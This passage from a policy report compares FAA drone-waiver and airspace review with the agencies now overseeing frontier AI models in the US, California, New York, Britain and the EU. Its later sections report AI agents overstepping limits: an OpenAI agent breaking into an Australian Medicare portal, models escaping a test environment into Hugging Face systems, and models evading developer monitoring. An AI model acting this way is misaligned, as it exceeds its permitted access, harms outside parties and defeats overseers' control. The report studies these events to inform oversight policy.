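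Applicants were still confused five years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 15 industry representatives for its report *Drones* (2023). More than half said the FAA had not made clear what it looked for in a request. Some had waited through long reviews or received conflicting information from different FAA offices. FAA officials acknowledged the process was complex.

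GAO made four recommendations, and three remained open in March 2026. The FAA had published a video and a list of questions to help applicants, but no guidance on how it reviews a request or which offices take part. Officials said they had been concentrating on a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. That is a defensible use of scarce staff, but companies have had to use the unexplained process in the meantime.

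Of GAO's recommendations, the FAA has closed only the one to write down a formal process for learning from experience, which it did in April 2024. GAO kept open the recommendation to use that process because the FAA was collecting lessons that applicants submitted but not analysing its own waiver reviews. The FAA could use those reviews to find out, for instance, which missing detail causes the most denials.

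### A queue of airspace requests

The FAA received 29,691 requests for airspace authorizations in 2017, up to December 1, or about 2,700 a month. Eight contractors and two federal employees reviewed them. A backlog grew, and applicants waited more than 90 days.

In a steady queue, the average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. With 2,700 requests arriving each month and each waiting three months, about 8,100 were pending. If the ten reviewers were just keeping pace with new arrivals, they were deciding about 32,400 requests a year, or 3,240 each. This assumption favours the FAA, because they would have been deciding fewer if the backlog was growing.

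The FAA expected 46,081 requests in 2018, 66,526 in 2019 and 90,509 in 2020. Each year's closing backlog is the opening backlog, plus new requests, minus decisions. The table compares doing nothing, hiring three more reviewers, and introducing automation at the rate the FAA predicted (25% of requests in 2018 and 92.3% after that).

| Change | Pending at end of 2018 | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
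| None: ten reviewers | 21,800 | 55,900 | 114,000 |
| Three more reviewers | 12,100 | 36,500 | 84,900 |
| Ten reviewers and automation | 10,300 | 0 | 0 |

Hiring three more reviewers would increase staff by 30%, but the backlog would still grow every year. An applicant joining the queue at the end of 2020 would wait about two years, compared with three and a half years without the hires. Many people would give up or fly illegally long before then. With automation, the original ten reviewers would clear the backlog by mid-May 2019 and have time to spare. Without automation, they would need 18 more colleagues to keep up with the 2020 requests.

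The FAA automated some drone approvals in October 2017, when it launched the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) at ten sites. The FAA maps maximum drone altitudes in advance, and operators submit the place, time and height of a flight through an approved company's app. LAANC approves flights within these limits in seconds. A person must decide on requests to fly higher or in unmapped areas.

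According to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing from late 2025, LAANC handled 93% of Part 107 airspace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, almost exactly the share the FAA had predicted. But the total had grown to about 601,000, far more than anyone had expected in 2018. At the 2017 pace, the agency would have needed 186 reviewers for these requests, not counting about 204,000 from recreational flyers.

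Automation did not shrink the staff. In 2018 the FAA thought it would need only four contractors for authorizations by 2020. For 2026 it budgeted for 24 contractors and 2.5 federal employees, who also handle airspace waivers and recreational flights. The comparable staff in 2018 was 16. Only a small share of Part 107 requests need manual review, but the total is so large that staff still had almost 40,000 to review by hand in 2025. Software could not settle these requests, so each one probably takes longer.

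Dividing the FAA's 2026 cost estimates by its expected requests gives about $4 for each LAANC request and $161 for each manual one. The LAANC figure leaves out the time air traffic controllers spend on some requests that need further coordination. Even so, the FAA could not realistically have matched LAANC's cost per request by hiring more staff.

LAANC works because it can check requests against a map. The FAA could not have automated its assessment of a new camera system in the same way, because a map doesn't show whether the system will spot a glider in time.

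### How approvals beyond line of sight rose

In June 2025 the inspector general reported that FAA approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight had risen 22-fold, from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. Yet *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the FAA had issued only 190 waivers for such flights, to 134 operators, by October 2024. That is less than 1% of the number of approvals in 2023.

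The FAA had also issued six air carrier certificates to delivery companies, and its exemptions for farming covered 38 drone models by April 2024. The exemptions may explain much of the increase, since many operators can fly the same model under similar conditions. But neither McNabb's account nor Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* breaks down the 26,870 approvals by type. The FAA forecast more than a million approvals by 2027, which suggests that an approval in this count often involves much less than a separate application review.

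LAANC probably contributed little to this increase, because it gives access to airspace and does not waive the requirement to keep a drone in sight. Hiring is also an unlikely explanation. At the 2017 workload of 293 applications per person, 26,870 separate reviews would have required 92 people. In 2018 the FAA had 18.5 people working on operational waivers and planned to have fewer by 2020. It does not appear to have published a later figure, so the contribution of extra staff is unknown, but only a very large increase in staff could explain a 22-fold rise.

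The effect of standard conditions is clearer in the waivers granted since then. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). GAO and the inspector general may have counted slightly different types of waivers, but that alone can't explain an increase from 190 to more than 1,000 in 14 months. During those months the FAA simplified approvals for police and fire departments.

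A police department that accepts a standard set of conditions can now get FAA approval in a few days instead of more than six months, according to Police1's *FAA announces drone waiver updates to enhance safety, expand operations*. That article is sponsored content and may overstate the old wait. In *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Overhaul*, a webinar by the police drone maker Skydio, a speaker said that about a dozen agencies had waited an average of 78 days under the old process. A drop from 78 days to a few is still a large improvement.

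Waivers for extreme emergencies show how standard conditions can replace some technical review. The drone must stay within 1,500 feet of its pilot, no more than 50 feet above the nearest obstacle and no more than 400 feet to the side of it, according to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*. Ordinary aircraft rarely fly that close to buildings and trees, so reviewers can rely partly on where the drone flies and less on its ability to detect other aircraft.

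The FAA has also started to approve shared services once and let several operators rely on them, so staff do not have to start over for each new operator. Drone traffic services, for example, help companies keep their drones apart. The FAA accepted the first such service under a new process in May 2024, and that July it let several companies fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace in North Texas.

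Experience seems to have sped up other decisions too. McNabb reported that the average time to get an air carrier certificate for drone delivery fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. The later applicants may have been better prepared, or staff may have known what to ask. With only six certificates, it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

### What the test flights taught the FAA

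The FAA planned to use data from early flights to write its general rule. Through its BEYOND programme, which began in October 2020, it worked with eight lead participants, including the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma. By the end of 2024, they and their partners had made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight.

However, nearly all of these flights had a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft. Fewer than 763 of the first 44,000 or so flights beyond the pilot's sight took place without one. Companies want to stop using observers because paying people to stand along a route removes much of the saving from using a drone. The programme therefore produced little evidence about the flights businesses most want to make.

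Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. FAA data showed that one operator had used observers, but the operator told the auditors that it had not. The auditors also found conflicting flight counts and operators listed under the wrong programme. Staff entered some of the data by hand, and the FAA did not combine records from its different offices. Two participants accounted for 95% of flights beyond sight, so an error in either one's records could distort the overall figures.

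The FAA also stopped collecting data on economic and social benefits because its rule writers decided they no longer needed it. That may have been reasonable for a safety rule. But the FAA stopped collecting data on community engagement too, and the auditors worried that the agency would not know whether people living under drone routes accepted the flights.

In 2022, the inspector general had already found planning, data and organizational problems in BEYOND's predecessor. The FAA agreed to all seven of the 2025 recommendations, including one for a single searchable database, and aimed to carry them out by May 31, 2026. In August 2026, the Department of Transportation invited new lead participants to apply, as another of the recommendations called for.

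### Aircraft that do not broadcast

Most waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight rely on ADS-B. An aircraft with an ADS-B transmitter finds its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second. The drone or its operator receives the signal, and either a person or the drone's software steers the drone away from the aircraft.

A drone that relies on ADS-B signals to detect other aircraft will miss any that are not broadcasting. Federal rules do not require transmitters on many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and low-flying helicopters, and some military and police aircraft may turn theirs off. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest option today would be ADS-B plus a camera, a microphone system or ground radar. Each of these additions has drawbacks. For example, microphones work best in quiet, remote places, and extra equipment on the drone adds weight.

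Drones could also broadcast their own positions, but the FAA generally prohibits this over ADS-B because so many drones could overload the frequencies. The FAA wants a new technology that lets drones and other aircraft exchange information. GAO found that the FAA had not set technical milestones or said who would develop what, and recommended that it do both. The Transportation Department agreed. Congress wants a plan for the whole future airspace system by May 2027.

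### The proposed general rule

The FAA's proposed general rule, Part 108, would let companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight without an individual waiver. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to benefit emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final as of December 3, 2026. A 2024 law gave the agency four months to propose the rule, but it did so on August 7, 2025, almost 11 months late. The law allowed another 16 months for the final version, which makes it due on December 7, 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since July 10, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

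Much of the dispute is about who must give way. Drones flying under Part 107 must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone flying beyond its operator's sight. That requirement would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the airspace around major airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

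A crop duster's pilot cannot easily yield to a drone that is too small to see. The pilot can buy equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position, but that moves part of the cost of drone safety to people who do not fly drones. Under the waiver system, a reviewer can ask whether crop dusters work along a particular route. Under a general rule, the FAA has to choose one answer for thousands of routes, which can remove the queue but has also made the rule difficult to write.

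Waivers gave the agency time to learn, but findings from GAO and the inspector general suggest it used that time poorly. If staff had systematically analysed their decisions, they would have had better evidence about which routes and detection systems were safe enough for a general rule.

### Staff losses and AI-assisted review

The FAA lost staff in 2025, as NHTSA did. No public document appears to show how many people left the offices that review drones. Federal headcounts would also exclude most of the people who review airspace requests, since 24 of the 26.5 posts planned for 2026 are for contractors. Turnover was already a problem before 2025. All but one of BEYOND's lead participants had seen their FAA programme manager change.

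In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to begin deploying AI tools within 120 days to speed up Part 107 waiver reviews (Federal Register, 2025). The tools must help assess risk, find similar past decisions and recommend consistent conditions. They must also identify types of flight that the FAA approves so often that a general rule could replace the waivers, as *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster US Innovation and Airspace Security* explains.

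The last task may be the most valuable. AI was not needed to notice that 1,800 waivers allowed night flying, but patterns among flights beyond the pilot's sight are harder to spot because the routes, drones and detection systems vary. Finding similar decisions could also reduce the conflicting answers that applicants received. However, a tool trained to be consistent could repeat an early mistake. If a reviewer once accepted a weak detection system, the tool might recommend the same conditions for the next hundred applicants. Inspections would help reveal such errors, but the FAA has historically had few inspection results.

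Evans reports in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* that the FAA now uses AI in several ways, from formal tools to inspectors asking a model about the agency's own regulations. Applicants also use AI to write their applications. This could prevent many incomplete applications, which were a problem for the FAA in 2018. But a polished explanation will become weaker evidence that a company understands its own risks, so reviewers will need to rely more on flight records and demonstrations. The FAA may also receive more applications because they are easier to write, which would use up some of the time its AI tools save.

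The FAA does not appear to have published figures on how much time its AI tools save or how often reviewers overrule them. The agency could test the tools by having experienced staff review a random sample of applications without seeing the tools' recommendations, then comparing their decisions with those recommendations.

### What the FAA gave up in scrutiny

Under LAANC, the FAA exercises its judgement when it sets the altitudes on the map, rather than when it receives each flight request. The Air Line Pilots Association objected in 2018 that the FAA had not evaluated the risks of processing requests this way. The FAA replied that LAANC was an administrative system that did not change its safety requirements. That is mostly right, because a reviewer using the same map would presumably have approved the same flights. But nobody now checks ordinary requests for anything odd, and a mistake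 in the map affects every flight in that area until someone corrects it.

The FAA gave up a little more oversight with the night-flying rule. Under the waiver system, it knew which operators flew at night and could set conditions for each one. Now it relies on a test for operators and a light on the drone. This seems a sensible trade because, after about 1,800 similar approvals, staff were unlikely to learn much from another.

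Approving police and fire departments under standard conditions risks a larger loss if departments do not follow those conditions. A reviewer who spends months on an application may find that a department has trained only two pilots or has no plan for a lost radio link. Approval within a few days makes it less likely that anyone will notice such problems. There is little public evidence on whether flights became less safe as approvals increased.

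Inspections could give the FAA some of the information it no longer gets from applications, at a modest cost. There are more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the agency could visit a random sample of 100 holders a year. If 5% of holders were breaking their conditions, inspectors would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one violator and could roughly estimate how common violations were. The FAA could then tighten the standard conditions or make approval easier, depending on the results.

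## The agencies now overseeing frontier AI

Drone operators must get permission before flying near an airport, but no federal law requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model. Still, several government bodies already do parts of a licensing office's job. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones the government needs early access to. Commerce has used export controls to make a company withdraw two models. California has companies file safety information with its emergency management office, and New York will soon give a similar role to its financial regulator.

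### What the executive order asks companies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The text published in the Federal Register opens by declaring that the country refuses to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order deals with protecting government computers from attacks that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also sets up a voluntary procedure for new models.

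The NSA administers classified benchmarks that measure a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

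The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts are in a position to catch errors, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a published benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models to score well or badly on it. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules on who gets early access.

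Even so, a working benchmark would be an achievement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would first need a government test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, but an official gave CBS News no information about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Axios reported that the White House planned to show it only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all redacted (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly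 revealed*, 2026).

### Nineteen days of export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let a limited group of organizations use the model to look for vulnerabilities but held back a full public release. In June it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with additional guardrails.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the action as a directive to halt foreign use, and the Brennan Center (2026) called it a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Americans lost access too. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality,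 which it presumably had no way to check overnight.

On June 26, Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The controls on the two models' general release lasted 19 days and ended on July 1.

The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls for the Commerce Department. No public document appears to identify the officials who judged Mythos and Fable, their qualifications, or the tests they relied on. The NSA or Commerce's testing centre may have done the technical work. If so, the bureau would have needed only lawyers and licensing officers to act on the results.

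Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been less alarmed by the model than hostile to its maker, Anthropic. The company had been fighting with the administration for months over limits on military use of its models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

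### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned a general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". According to Stratfor, the company complied but did not want such vetting to become the long-term norm. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

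In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing because the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare. Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Lee thought the delay to GPT-5.6 showed that the government had a new policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

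By its own terms, the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not refute Conner, because Commerce's export powers do not come from the order.

The description fits Mythos better than GPT-5.6. From June 12, Anthropic could not lawfully supply Mythos to foreign users, and Commerce then allowed it to serve a list of approved organizations, which is a permit in the ordinary sense. Nobody had forbidden OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, so the company was agreeing to a request. But the request was hard to refuse because Anthropic had lost two products two weeks earlier.

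Under an ordinary permit system, an applicant would know what to file, who decides, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. Conner lists questions more basic than these that were still open in October, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. The participating companies presumably know some of the answers, but a new developer deciding whether to build a frontier model would have to guess.

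### CAISSI's money, leaders and silence

The Commerce Department's testing centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements give its staff access to models before public release, but only on terms the companies accept.

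CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That would pay about 63 people at the salary of a California senior transportation engineer, with nothing left for benefits, offices or computing. People who can test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that develop them. CAISSI does not appear to have published its current headcount or a list of staff qualifications. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

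It has also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarizing a story in The Information. The Associated Press reported in November that,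 according to two former officials, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Moving the testers closer to the people who decide about releases could reduce those problems and might also bring the centre more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company. Testers can guard against this by publishing their results, which would make later changes easier to notice.

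But CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations. In June the White House ordered limits on the centre's public reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. Some findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons should stay secret, but the centre could still publish which models it tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed what it found.

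Less is known about what federal officials do once a model is on the market. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. CAISSI has no known power to demand a company's logs after an incident, though it can ask for them and the company may well agree. Commerce's strongest known sanction is the one it used in June, which cut off everyone's access to the models.

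### California's emergency services office

California nearly created a specialized AI regulator in 2024. Early versions of Senate Bill 1047 included a Frontier Model Division that would have received developers' safety certifications and issued guidance. Legislators replaced the division with a smaller board before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less of the government. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that earn more than $500 million a year count as "large" developers and have extra duties. They must describe in a framework how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

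| What the company files | Who must file it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk, reviewed at least yearly | Large developers | The public |
| A transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
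| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The framework must explain how the company follows national and international standards and agreed industry practices, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). But the state does not approve the framework or the model, so a company can release a model as soon as it has published the required report.

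The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It has long taken urgent reports and alerted other agencies, so it is suited to receiving companies' reports of critical safety incidents. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reading a company's assessment of whether its model might evade human control is much further from the office's usual work.

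No public document appears to give the number of people who handle these filings or what the work costs. The emergency office has at least one person who has studied the law closely. Michael Chen joined it after working, while at Oxford, on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. Another member of the study's writing group has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI, which suggests that the office competes with AI companies for such people.

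The study describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

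The group has the stronger argument for now. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but only after someone discovers the violation. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In their account, the state still has to decide basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

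Late amendments also weakened the law. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A company may therefore have no duty to report a near miss, although those reports would be the most useful to an office trying to prevent a disaster.

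### New York's financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Enforcing that ban would have required someone to judge the risk, at least in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law.

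Under the amended act, large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has not evaluated AI models before, but it has licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015 and enforced cybersecurity rules for financial companies since 2017. Its examiners are used to requesting a company's documents and comparing them with what the company does. The amended act lets the office write rules and appears to let it recover its costs from the developers, so it could grow without competing for the state's general funds.

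The new office does not appear to have published a headcount or budget. Its ability to judge a safety framework will be unknown until it hires staff. Ziosi and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar approach, so companies may soon send much the same documents to three states, and each state will need staff to read them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is the strongest evidence that a public body can test frontier models well. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press comparison. In 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, many of whom had worked at AI companies or in university research groups.

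On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitated a well-secured company, and the institute had not planted any weaknesses in it. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

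OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so the test could distinguish between model generations. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. The network had no active defenders and the models ran with their safeguards off, so the result does not show that a member of the public could use them to break into an actively defended company. But it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest category.

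Such tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Eight months later the hardest network had been beaten too, so the institute needs a harder one to measure the next generation of models. A testing body has to keep paying skilled people to build new tests, even in years when it publishes few results.

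The institute depends on companies' cooperation. It has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, and it needs the developer's help to run a model with the safeguards removed. It can tell the company, ministers and the public what it found, but the company decides what to do.

American policy could affect that access. Conner asks whether the unpublished US framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule that gave American testers priority would delay the institute's access, while under a ban it could test models only after their public release.

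### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to a regulator with legal powers over frontier models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it is trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

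The company does not need approval before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These formal powers cover monitoring, investigation and sanctions more fully than any in the United States.

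The European AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025. Its staff also handled research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, so only some worked on frontier models, and the Commission does not appear to publish how many. The office has also sought outside help through a tender worth about €9 million for technical work on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The industry partly sets its own standard. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from developers, academics and campaign groups. Under the code, companies write a safety framework and send the office a report on each model. Staff then have to assess a long technical argument written by the people who know the model best. Staff can ask for the evidence behind it, which California's emergency office has no clear power to do.

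### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

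During those months, the government could not check for itself what the agent had seen, warn patients, or look for similar intrusions elsewhere. The effects stayed minor partly by luck, since nobody outside the company could limit them.

California's law would probably not have helped, even though OpenAI is based there. It requires a report if a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into a health database might meet neither condition. Any report would have gone confidentially to California's emergency office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government.

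## How far the vehicle and drone record predicts AI licensing

Most bodies that oversee frontier AI are too new to have decided many cases. The vehicle and drone agencies have a longer record.

| Agency and case | Reviewing staff | Funding | Who held the evidence | What the agency verified | How failures came to light | How quickly it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California motor vehicle department, Cruise (2023) | Unknown | Mostly the state's Motor Vehicle Account | Cruise | Certifications and other paperwork | Another government agency | Suspended permits after 22 days |
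| California motor vehicle department, Waymo on freeways (2026) | Unknown | Mostly the same account | Waymo; patrol officers saw one incident | Unknown whether it tested Waymo's first fix | Highway patrol and public video | Banned driverless freeway use 5 days after the traffic break |
| California utilities commission, Cruise (2023) | Unknown | Unknown | Cruise | That the passenger safety plan was complete | City agencies for blocked streets; unknown for the crash | Began penalty case after 60 days; fine after almost nine months |
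| Arizona, Uber (2018) | Nobody assigned to check the tests | No permit fee | Uber, then federal investigators | Vehicle registration | A death on a public road | Suspended tests after 8 days |
| Texas authorizations (since 2025) | Unknown | State budget; no fee | The companies | Title, registration, insurance and emergency plan | Unknown; no published complaint figures | No known sanctions |
| NHTSA | Unknown for automation; about 590 in the whole agency | Federal budget | The companies, which must answer its demands | Equipment on exempted vehicles | Largely companies' crash reports | Evaluations in a 2018–2019 sample open 617 days on average; Avride recall in about three months |
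| FAA drone approvals | 18.5 for operational waivers (2018); 26.5 for airspace requests (2026) | Federal budget | The operators | Place and height against a map; written risk explanations | Pilots' sightings; few inspections | Unknown |

The table gives the number of application reviewers only for the FAA, so these cases can't show whether agencies with more reviewers did better. The cases also overrepresent failure, because few people hear about it when an official stops a bad application. They can suggest what an AI licensing office would find difficult, but not how often it would fail.

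### Five predictions

A new AI licensing office would probably rely on company statements at first. Texas relies on them most. Its motor vehicle department must approve an application once staff confirm that it contains the required statements. NHTSA's review of Zoox's robotaxi is the best counterexample. The agency received nine appendices, asked for more and took 343 days, although it mostly judged equipment such as brakes and lights.

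An AI office has a better chance than a motor vehicle department of checking safety for itself, because it can run the model. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes millions of miles of driving, whereas the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra against Britain's hardest simulated network cost $168. The office would still depend on the company for information about anything its tests did not cover, such as how well the company protects the model from theft.

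Agencies also tend to learn of failures from outsiders. California's motor vehicle department learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a woman, and from the news and social media that robotaxis were stalling. But Waymo itself described in its recall report to NHTSA how its cars had entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026.

Outsiders may see less of what goes wrong with AI than with vehicles and drones. In July 2026, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the European AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. No bystander could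 have filmed the intrusion, so an AI agency would have to hear about it from the company or from a victim that noticed it.

The FAA's experience suggests that case-by-case review creates backlogs until a general rule replaces it. Ten people reviewing requests to fly near airports could not keep up, and the FAA granted about 1,800 waivers for night flying before it wrote a rule. But California's motor vehicle department has approved automated vehicle companies one at a time since 2014, with no public sign of a large backlog. It had only 36 permits in force in June 2026.

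AI licensing would look more like California's system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five frontier labs in its review of a proposed framework for mandatory testing by the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under that framework, the centre could not block a model's release, and a developer could proceed if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre had too few testers, developers would therefore release models untested instead of waiting in a queue.

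The evidence is mixed on whether an agency that can only suspend or revoke permits rarely does so. In August 2023, California's motor vehicle department had no other formal sanction against Cruise, and it negotiated a smaller fleet instead. Once it could ban cars only from freeways, it acted against Waymo within days. But the department counts 14 suspensions and three revocations since 2014, and it suspended Pony.ai quickly.

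The size of the business may matter more. Suspending Pony.ai stopped a few test cars, while Cruise was selling rides in San Francisco. An AI agency might hesitate to suspend a leading model, which has far more customers than either company, but the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. That is only one case, and the administration's quarrel with the company may explain it. A licensing law could also provide narrower sanctions, such as restricting a model's most dangerous cyber abilities to approved users and leaving the rest of the product on sale.

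In California, dividing authority between two state agencies left gaps in oversight. Neither agency publicly considered San Diego's worry about stalled cars on its trolley tracks before Waymo got permission to sell rides there. But a second agency can also fill a gap, as NHTSA did when it investigated Pony.ai's software.

The federal arrangements for AI may have a gap of this kind. The NSA's benchmarks measure cyber abilities, so a model that was much better at designing pathogens than at breaking into computers might never meet the threshold for early government access. The Commerce Department's centre could still test the model under a voluntary agreement but could not delay its release.

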